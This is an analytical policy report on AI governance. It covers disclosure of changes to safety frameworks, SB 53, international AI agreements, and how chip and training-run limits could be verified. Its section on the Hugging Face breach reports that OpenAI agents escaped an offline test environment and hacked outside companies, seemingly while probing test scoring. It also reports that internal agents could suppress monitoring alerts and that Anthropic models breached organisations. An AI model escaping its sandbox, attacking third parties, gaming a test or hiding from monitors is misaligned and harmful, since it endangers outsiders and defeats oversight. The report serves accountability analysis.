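Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks, so it matters whether outsiders notice. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive ones commitment by commitment. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of it.

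Eight revisions came with an account of the changes, and they contained 392 material changes in total. Readers could not identify 64% of these from the accounts, or 30% if a vague mention of the general area counts as disclosure. For example, Google DeepMind's framework had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research. The new version dropped that number, while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

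Across twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Whether or not companies meant to hide the changes, readers could not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

The study has some weaknesses. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputes, and AI models did the independent checks. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. The percentages also exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

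The study includes some early evidence on SB 53's duty to explain material changes. The share of hidden changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, but they show no improvement. Zhu found no published account of the changes xAI made to its framework in June 2026, and does not say whether this broke the law.

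Part of the problem is the law's wording, which lets a company explain why it changed its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would largely meet that requirement.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to press reports at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

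Disclosure worked well up to a point. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that it alone had made, and journalists reported the change within days. But no customer or regulator could make Anthropic keep its pledge to pause. SB 53 does not require a framework to include such a pledge, and it lets companies amend their frameworks.

Attention to the pledge also obscured the rest of the revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were additions. Anthropic did not mention in its account that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. It had published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, but not of this one, the largest.

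The removal does not prove that Anthropic became less careful. In August 2026 it paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks while it improved security, although no pledge required it to. But it could decide when to pause and for how long, whereas a binding pledge would have let outsiders hold it to a standard set in advance. The episode also shows a problem with making voluntary frameworks enforceable. If a company can be penalized for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. California's penalty is probably too small to explain Anthropic's decision, but a larger one would strengthen the incentive to promise less.

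### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

SB 53 did not require the developer to report the breach. California officials said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The models had escaped the developer's control and attacked another company, but nobody died or was injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

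On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files when they were supposed to be working in isolation, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The public could compare OpenAI's account with an outside one, which no disclosure law had guaranteed, although the investigators still depended on OpenAI for access.

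California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices. He said the Hugging Face breach was "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His office says it cannot tell how far the problem extends because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says its response has been extensive and transparent, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

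California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). That matters little to a company of OpenAI's size unless the violations number in the many thousands. Bonta's more serious demands are that a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. Such an order could change how OpenAI tests its models, and it would be based on long-established general laws.

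Bonta's suit also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The disclosure therefore reached someone who could take legal action against the company. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. Legislators could counter this by making such reports mandatory and penalising companies more heavily for withholding problems than for admitting them.

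OpenAI changed its conduct well before the suit. It paused some training for two weeks in August, tightened its test environments and later shelved a planned model release over safety concerns. It is hard to say how much of this came from disclosure, since a company that finds its agents attacking outsiders has its own reasons to stop them. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April. OpenAI's admission may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, or made it easier to admit what it already knew.

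### Who learns of an incident, and when?

OpenAI also learned of a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, before it told the Australian government. Until then, officials could not use what OpenAI knew to warn patients or look for further damage. The incident deadlines in the EU, California and New York would not have solved this problem, because they require a company to report to the authorities that made the rule. None of them requires an American developer to warn a foreign government whose systems were harmed, and governments are still discussing international reporting schemes. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but it may not yet know about the breach.

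Even when a report arrives on time, few people may see it. California's Office of Emergency Services can share incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025), but the public will get only the anonymised yearly digest. The main audience is therefore a small number of officials, who need the expertise to tell a serious incident from a trivial one.

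System cards have the opposite problem, since they are public but few readers can check them. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders would have needed the test results and access to the model without its safeguards to judge whether that conclusion was right.

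*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify it. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is persuasive for now, and even Ziosi and colleagues say California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York's new office may do better if the state gives it enough technical staff.

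### Burden, secrecy and paper compliance

Opponents of state laws complain most about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of publishing a safety framework.

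Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues more persuasively that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The frontier laws largely avoid this problem because their strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the states have copied much from one another. A federal minimum could reduce the remaining differences, though companies would still have to comply with any stricter state law. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also supports disclosure, arguing that reporting rules leave companies free to experiment, while fixed technical requirements or approvals before release would not.

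Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Tran argues that in the EU they can invoke secrecy with little evidence and so delay enforcement. Regulators need to see some of these secrets, but the public usually does not. Confidential reports to the regulator therefore address this concern reasonably well, provided the regulator can challenge redactions, since otherwise the company decides what counts as a secret.

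The same approach can help with security, because a detailed account of a model's safeguards might help someone get around them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that companies use only in-house. It identifies what developers should disclose about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of each disclosure. The scheme is intended for both public documents and private reports to regulators.

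A company can publish every required document and still tell readers little, or it can decide that it is better off not disclosing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws that require companies to disclose their training data, including a California law that sets no standard format. It argues that a developer may rationally ignore such a law if the penalty is smaller than what it would face once copyright holders or privacy regulators saw the data. Heavier fines would weaken that incentive, and a standard format would let outsiders compare companies and notice what a company had left out.

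## What have governments agreed internationally on AI?

A national disclosure law applies only within that country, as the Medicare breach in Australia showed, and no international agreement on AI makes up for that limit. Since 2019 governments have signed many declarations on AI and one treaty, but they have not created any international body that can inspect or punish an AI company.

### Who was left out

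A 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General found that only the G7 members had joined all seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven included the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The report listed 118 states, most of them in the global South, that had joined none. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher at the time, rounds this figure to a hundred.

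The count somewhat overstates the exclusion because it leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which every UNESCO member adopted. International talks have also included more states since 2024. The UN has opened a yearly discussion of AI to all 193 of its members, and about 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration from a February 2026 summit in New Delhi. But neither the discussion nor the declaration gives a state any power over an AI company. The groups that test models or exchange warnings are still small, and Kenya is the only African country in the main network of testing institutes.

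### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) traces both to the 2024 Global Digital Compact. They are modest compared with earlier proposals, some of which were modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Chesterman, governments discussing the matter at the UN in 2024 did not want anything ambitious and lacked the money for it.

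The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, without recommending policies. They cannot demand data from companies, and their mandate excludes military AI. At the Global Dialogue, governments discuss the panel's findings with companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

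When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can only write reports, but governments without their own AI experts may come to rely on its account of the risks, which would reduce the influence of American companies and institutes on that subject.

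### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's chairmanship in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code has eleven actions, such as testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. Companies answer a long questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers.

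Anyone can therefore read these reports, unlike most of the returns that governments file under the Biological Weapons Convention. But companies choose whether to take part, and the OECD does not check their answers against what they do. The thirteen companies that pledged to report at the start included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies. Seven were Japanese, which suggests that a government's sponsorship of a scheme affects who joins it.

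### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must give people a way to challenge serious violations, appoint independent overseers and report periodically to the other members.

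The treaty is weakest on frontier AI. Its full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state may either apply those duties or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. No international court or inspectorate enforces it, so a person whose rights an AI system violates must go to a national court or regulator.

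The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late 2025 more than a dozen states and the EU had signed it, but too few had ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, four months before President Trump took office.

### Summits and safety institutes

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. France hosted the next summit in 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Chesterman reports that many attendees found it closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration,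 but both endorsed the later New Delhi declaration, which focused more on spreading AI's benefits.

Several governments also set up institutes to test advanced models. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes. The United States and Britain were its most prominent members, and China was not a member. Britain and the United States later removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The network's members run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The first joint test used a Meta model with public weights and showed that small differences in method could change the scores, which matters if one government is to rely on another's tests.

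The network has no right of access to a company's models. An institute that wants to test a closed model before release must make its own agreement with the developer. Open-weight models are easier to test, which is why American and British testers could assess Moonshot's Kimi K3 even though China does not belong to the network.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What it can require | What it can see | Enforcement |
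|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Nothing from states or companies | Published research and what others volunteer | None |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing | Participants' own statements | None |
| Hiroshima reports | Companies that volunteer | Nothing | Companies' own answers | None |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | National protections and periodic reports | States' reports | National courts and regulators |
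| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing | Open-weight models, and closed ones if the developer agrees | None |
| Summits | Governments the host invites | Nothing | Public pledges | None |
| American–Chinese dialogue | Two governments | Nothing in its published terms | What each side chooses to tell | None |

### The American–Chinese dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, had no regular government talks on its risks until September 2026. That month they held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the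 governments announced that they would continue the talks, which Beijing calls an AI dialogue, and create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Bessent wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The incident channel is the most concrete part, but the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not given a starting date or said which incidents the channel would cover and what each side would share.

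United Daily News reported that the next meeting would be on 27 November. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, describing the meeting as upcoming and suggesting that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the US or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without hurting anyone, so a channel for serious harm might have carried no warning about them, but a channel for website break-ins would have covered a similar attack on a Chinese company.

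Triolo also points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Neither has clearly done so, because California's reporting law and China's rule on cybersecurity incidents both have gaps. Until that changes, either government could share only what its companies volunteer or its officials discover.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's account says only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under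 human control. In the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The difference matters because an officer who approves only the operation may have no say over the targets that software picks later.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding did not ease the competition over chips. Three days before the presidents met, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

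### How the autonomous weapons talks ended

Lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, and seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations.

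They did not succeed. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing treaty.

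The treaty has 128 members and decides by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that the other 127 support. Most countries wanted to work towards a new treaty, according to an Associated Press report that WFTV carried. Campaigners blamed military powers, mainly Russia but also the United States, for blocking stronger language. Both countries are leading developers of such weapons and want fewer limits on them. Delegates also soften texts when they expect an objection, so formal vetoes alone understate the effect of the consensus rule.

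A month earlier, 163 states, or 84% of the UN's membership, had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the majority could not turn its view into law in Geneva.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could get around the consensus rule by taking a treaty to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March, but the Assembly adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3, and it came into force the next year. A ban adopted this way would bind only the states that joined. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it. The best argument for consensus is that a ban without the main military powers would not restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons. But the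 consensus rule has also let those powers keep developing the weapons through more than ten years of talks.

### What the governments want

The Trump administration opposes central international control of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but conceded that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". His officials argue that heavy rules would smother a young industry whose benefits far outweigh its harms, that governments answerable to their own citizens should decide how to regulate it, not international officials, and that America's lead is a safeguard. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

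The second argument is serious because voters cannot remove an international regulator, but it applies more to a body that could license models than to a panel of scientists. The third would persuade few governments outside America's alliances, since they would have to trust the strongest party to restrain itself. Trump's position is also not wholly consistent. After meeting Xi, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He does not speak for all American politicians, since at least one House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

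China says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Its foreign ministry repeated this on 28 September, Xinhua reported, and said Beijing was ready to continue its talks with Washington. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A World Internet Conference report, written by a largely Chinese group of experts and not by the government, makes the case more fully. It argues that AI's risks cross borders, so no country can contain them alone, and that separate national efforts leave gaps. It also argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may harm the countries that impose them. China has an interest in this position, since it has more support in the General Assembly than in groups of rich democracies, and American chip controls hurt it directly.

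The EU prefers binding law based on individual rights. It has its own AI Act, signed the Council of Europe convention, and supported the UN panel when the United States did not. European governments are less united on military questions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland pressed for negotiations on autonomous weapons, while others put more weight on keeping the large military powers involved. The Netherlands issued a joint statement with China in 2026 that backed multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad. The Dutch foreign minister also opposed an American bill to tighten export controls on chip-making equipment, which the Dutch company ASML supplies. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, told the *South China Morning Post* that Europe lacks the capital and energy to lead in frontier AI, so it wants to take part in talks about the rules.

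Most other states want something different from AI rules than the leading powers do. China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity drew more than 140 sponsors, which suggests that many governments care at least as much about getting the technology as about restraining it. But some want firm limits, above all on weapons that others might use against them. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador to the Geneva talks. Australia has a different concern. Although it is an American ally with its own safety institute, it would not have learned of the Medicare breach through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

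### How a norm can matter without enforcement

Officials often copy an existing standard when writing rules. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, whose definition is not legally binding. The effect is small, because a definition determines which systems a law covers but not what companies may do with them. Still, a shared definition makes national laws easier to combine later.

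The safety frameworks are a more important example. Companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish them, with no penalty for breaking the promise. California, New York and the EU's code of practice have since made this a duty. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, so the summit probably did more to spread the practice than to start it.

A norm can also make a breach harder to explain, as the ban on biological weapons has done. Human control over nuclear weapons may be becoming a norm of this kind. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must decide on nuclear use, and two years later Trump, who has reversed much of Biden's AI policy, described a broader understanding. Chesterman notes Maas's view that support is growing for a ban on AI in nuclear command. But the promise is easy to make, since neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war and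 no outsider can see whether either army keeps it.

The norm on autonomous weapons looks weaker. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. The history of landmines also shows how war can weaken a norm. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and even some that stayed out used fewer of them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty because they decided they might need the mines.

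## Could an international agreement on AI or biotechnology be verified?

The five countries that left the landmine treaty did so openly, so their neighbours could respond. Governments negotiating over AI or biology would worry more about a rival secretly breaking an agreement it had signed. Outsiders' ability to detect cheating would depend partly on the technology, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a flask of microbes, and partly on how much each state would let foreigners see.

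### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rivals in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop, but states seldom agree to limit military spending, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) put at about 2.2% of world output in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

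Monitoring must therefore be likely enough to detect cheating without giving either side a large military advantage. No agreement will hold if the checks that reassure one state endanger the other.

Coe and Vaynman express this in a model of two states, one of which could arm in secret. Suppose its rival has only spies and satellites to rely on. An agreement can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

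The right-hand side is what the first state expects to gain by cheating for one period, say a year. The work costs k and produces the weapon with probability λ. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the agreement collapsed. The left-hand side is what the state expects to lose. S is the value the two states save by not racing, and so the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheating state loses that reward if the work succeeds, since everyone then sees the weapon, or if the work fails but the rival's spies notice the work, which they do with probability τ. δ, slightly below 1, discounts later payoffs.

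With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G, 1 for k and 10% for λ, and no discount, cheating brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If spies have a 10% chance of noticing, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.09) × 10 = 1.9, so the state cheats. If they have a 40% chance, the expected loss is 4.6, so it complies. Inspectors could raise the chance of detection, but a state may prefer the arms race if it expects them to help its rival in a war.

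Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had hidden weapons at first, but in their account it kept obstructing when it had nothing left to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, though three cases can't show that the trade-off explains every failure.

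### Which technologies can inspectors check?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The harder it is for outsiders to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, the more inspectors need to see. This difficulty depends on the technology's physical traces, how differently factories make the military and civilian versions, where armies deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it from one use to the other.

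Vaynman and Volpe also consider how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. When use is widespread, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. They classify 24 military technologies by these two measures.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: agreements, with a wide choice of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements, with limited access for inspectors |
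| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". They claim that technology makes an agreement easier or harder when other things are equal, not that it determines whether states reach one.

AI as a whole looks like a dead-zone technology because the same chips and methods can produce a chatbot or a system for choosing targets, and inspecting one data centre may expose the data of thousands of customers. A limit on the largest training runs is more promising because few companies can carry them out and the sites are easy to spot. But inspectors could not tell from a building what its owner wanted a model for, so the limit would have to cover every run above a certain size, including harmless ones. This would make the limit easier to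 check but harder to accept.

Biology is also hard to check by this standard. Microbes are invisible to the naked eye, the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and hospitals, farms and food companies all use the technology. Armies use the technology much less, so a visit to a vaccine factory mostly endangers trade secrets. Visits to defence laboratories are more sensitive because they could reveal which diseases a country cannot protect its soldiers against. The United States raised both worries when it rejected the biological protocol in 2001. Inspectors could watch the few laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes, but a state could cheat by working elsewhere.

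### How nuclear safeguards and START work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the accounts. For plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb. Between visits it relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper includes a draft treaty on AI that borrows heavily from arms control.

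Nuclear material accounts cover only what a state declares. Iraq ran a secret uranium programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. Since 1997, states have been able to sign an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other places and look for traces of undeclared work. Intelligence from member states also led the agency to undeclared work in Iran. But detecting a violation does not guarantee that it will be stopped. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea, which it suspected of making more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

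The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged the locations of their weapons, diagrams of the sites and data from missile tests, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they had landed. They could then count a missile's warheads, which the host covered to hide their design. An earlier treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, let inspectors stand guard outside former missile factories for up to 13 years and weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left, without entering the factories.

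Much of this would work for AI. Chips have serial numbers, data centres have fixed locations, and cameras and seals could show whether anyone had moved equipment. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its electricity use and network traffic, but these would give only clues about what the chips were doing. START is a better political model than the IAEA because an AI agreement would need the two strongest powers to inspect each other, whereas the IAEA's compulsory checks apply to states without nuclear weapons.

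The accounting used to track nuclear material is less useful for AI and biotechnology. If someone steals plutonium, the accounts no longer balance, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place. Microbes pose the same problem.

### Declaring chips and data centres

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide ban on building it until it is safe. Many experts think the danger is much smaller. The proposal is still a good test of what verification would require, because governments that only wanted to slow or steer AI would need much of the same monitoring. Barnett (2026) makes this point in *The Closing Window*, though he also helped write the proposal.

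Under the proposal, each country would first have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, with an update every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored buildings. A country would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

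Larger clusters are harder to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. A hundred draw 70 kilowatts, which a small factory might use. To find those, officials would need sales records, interviews, informers and undercover work in the black market. The table shows how long each cluster would take to perform a given number of operations, using the paper's assumption that an H100 manages about 10^15 operations per second in practice. The paper proposes a ban above 10^24 operations, while California's threshold for regulating a developer is 10^26.

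| H100 chips in one cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations | When officials would have registered clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would require inspectors to find clusters of about a hundred chips. With a limit of 10^26, they could concentrate on clusters of several thousand, which are much easier to find. The proposed treaty sets the stricter limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and because more efficient training methods would gradually weaken a looser limit. This makes it much harder to verify than a treaty that covered only today's largest models.

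New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies are involved in making them. The main ones are TSMC, ASML, which is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns, and the two or three firms that dominate specialised memory. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a registered data centre.

### Monitoring training runs

Developers could freely train models using fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The limit of 10^24 is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit. Companies could keep running existing models.

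Inspectors would have to check that a data centre was only running old models and not training a new one. With today's methods, chips exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent large training runs. An operator could also declare every job, and the treaty's technical staff could repeat some to see whether the results matched. If neither method gave enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off while inspectors watched. That would be easy to verify but would also end the useful work the treaty was supposed to allow.

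A limit on computing would fail if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less, so the proposal also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The research ban is the weakest part of the scheme because researchers, unlike chips, can emigrate or work on forbidden ideas at home.

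### Inspecting suspected sites and protecting secrets

Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. Each country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's executive council, up to 20 times a year. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which only a three-quarters vote can stop an inspection.

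Adopting that rule would help with smaller countries, but no vote could force inspectors into a Chinese or American military base. The proposal relies partly on each power's own spies and on whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum. This is a sensible precaution, because a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when the Biological Weapons Convention's own procedures could not.

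To protect secrets, the proposal would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices and would log their access to training data. Military sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Each concession would make it easier to hide a banned project at the site. Although the inspectors would have to keep secrets, the treaty's technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to the American and Chinese governments. Training code that a Japanese or French company submitted for approval could therefore reach governments whose companies compete with that company.

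The authors also see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where they would be easier to disable if a state broke the agreement. For the state that owns the chips, this is the danger that Coe and Vaynman's security requirement addresses, because the register of data centres would also be a list of targets. The register might reveal little about the largest sites, which intelligence agencies probably know about already, but access inside the buildings would reveal much more.

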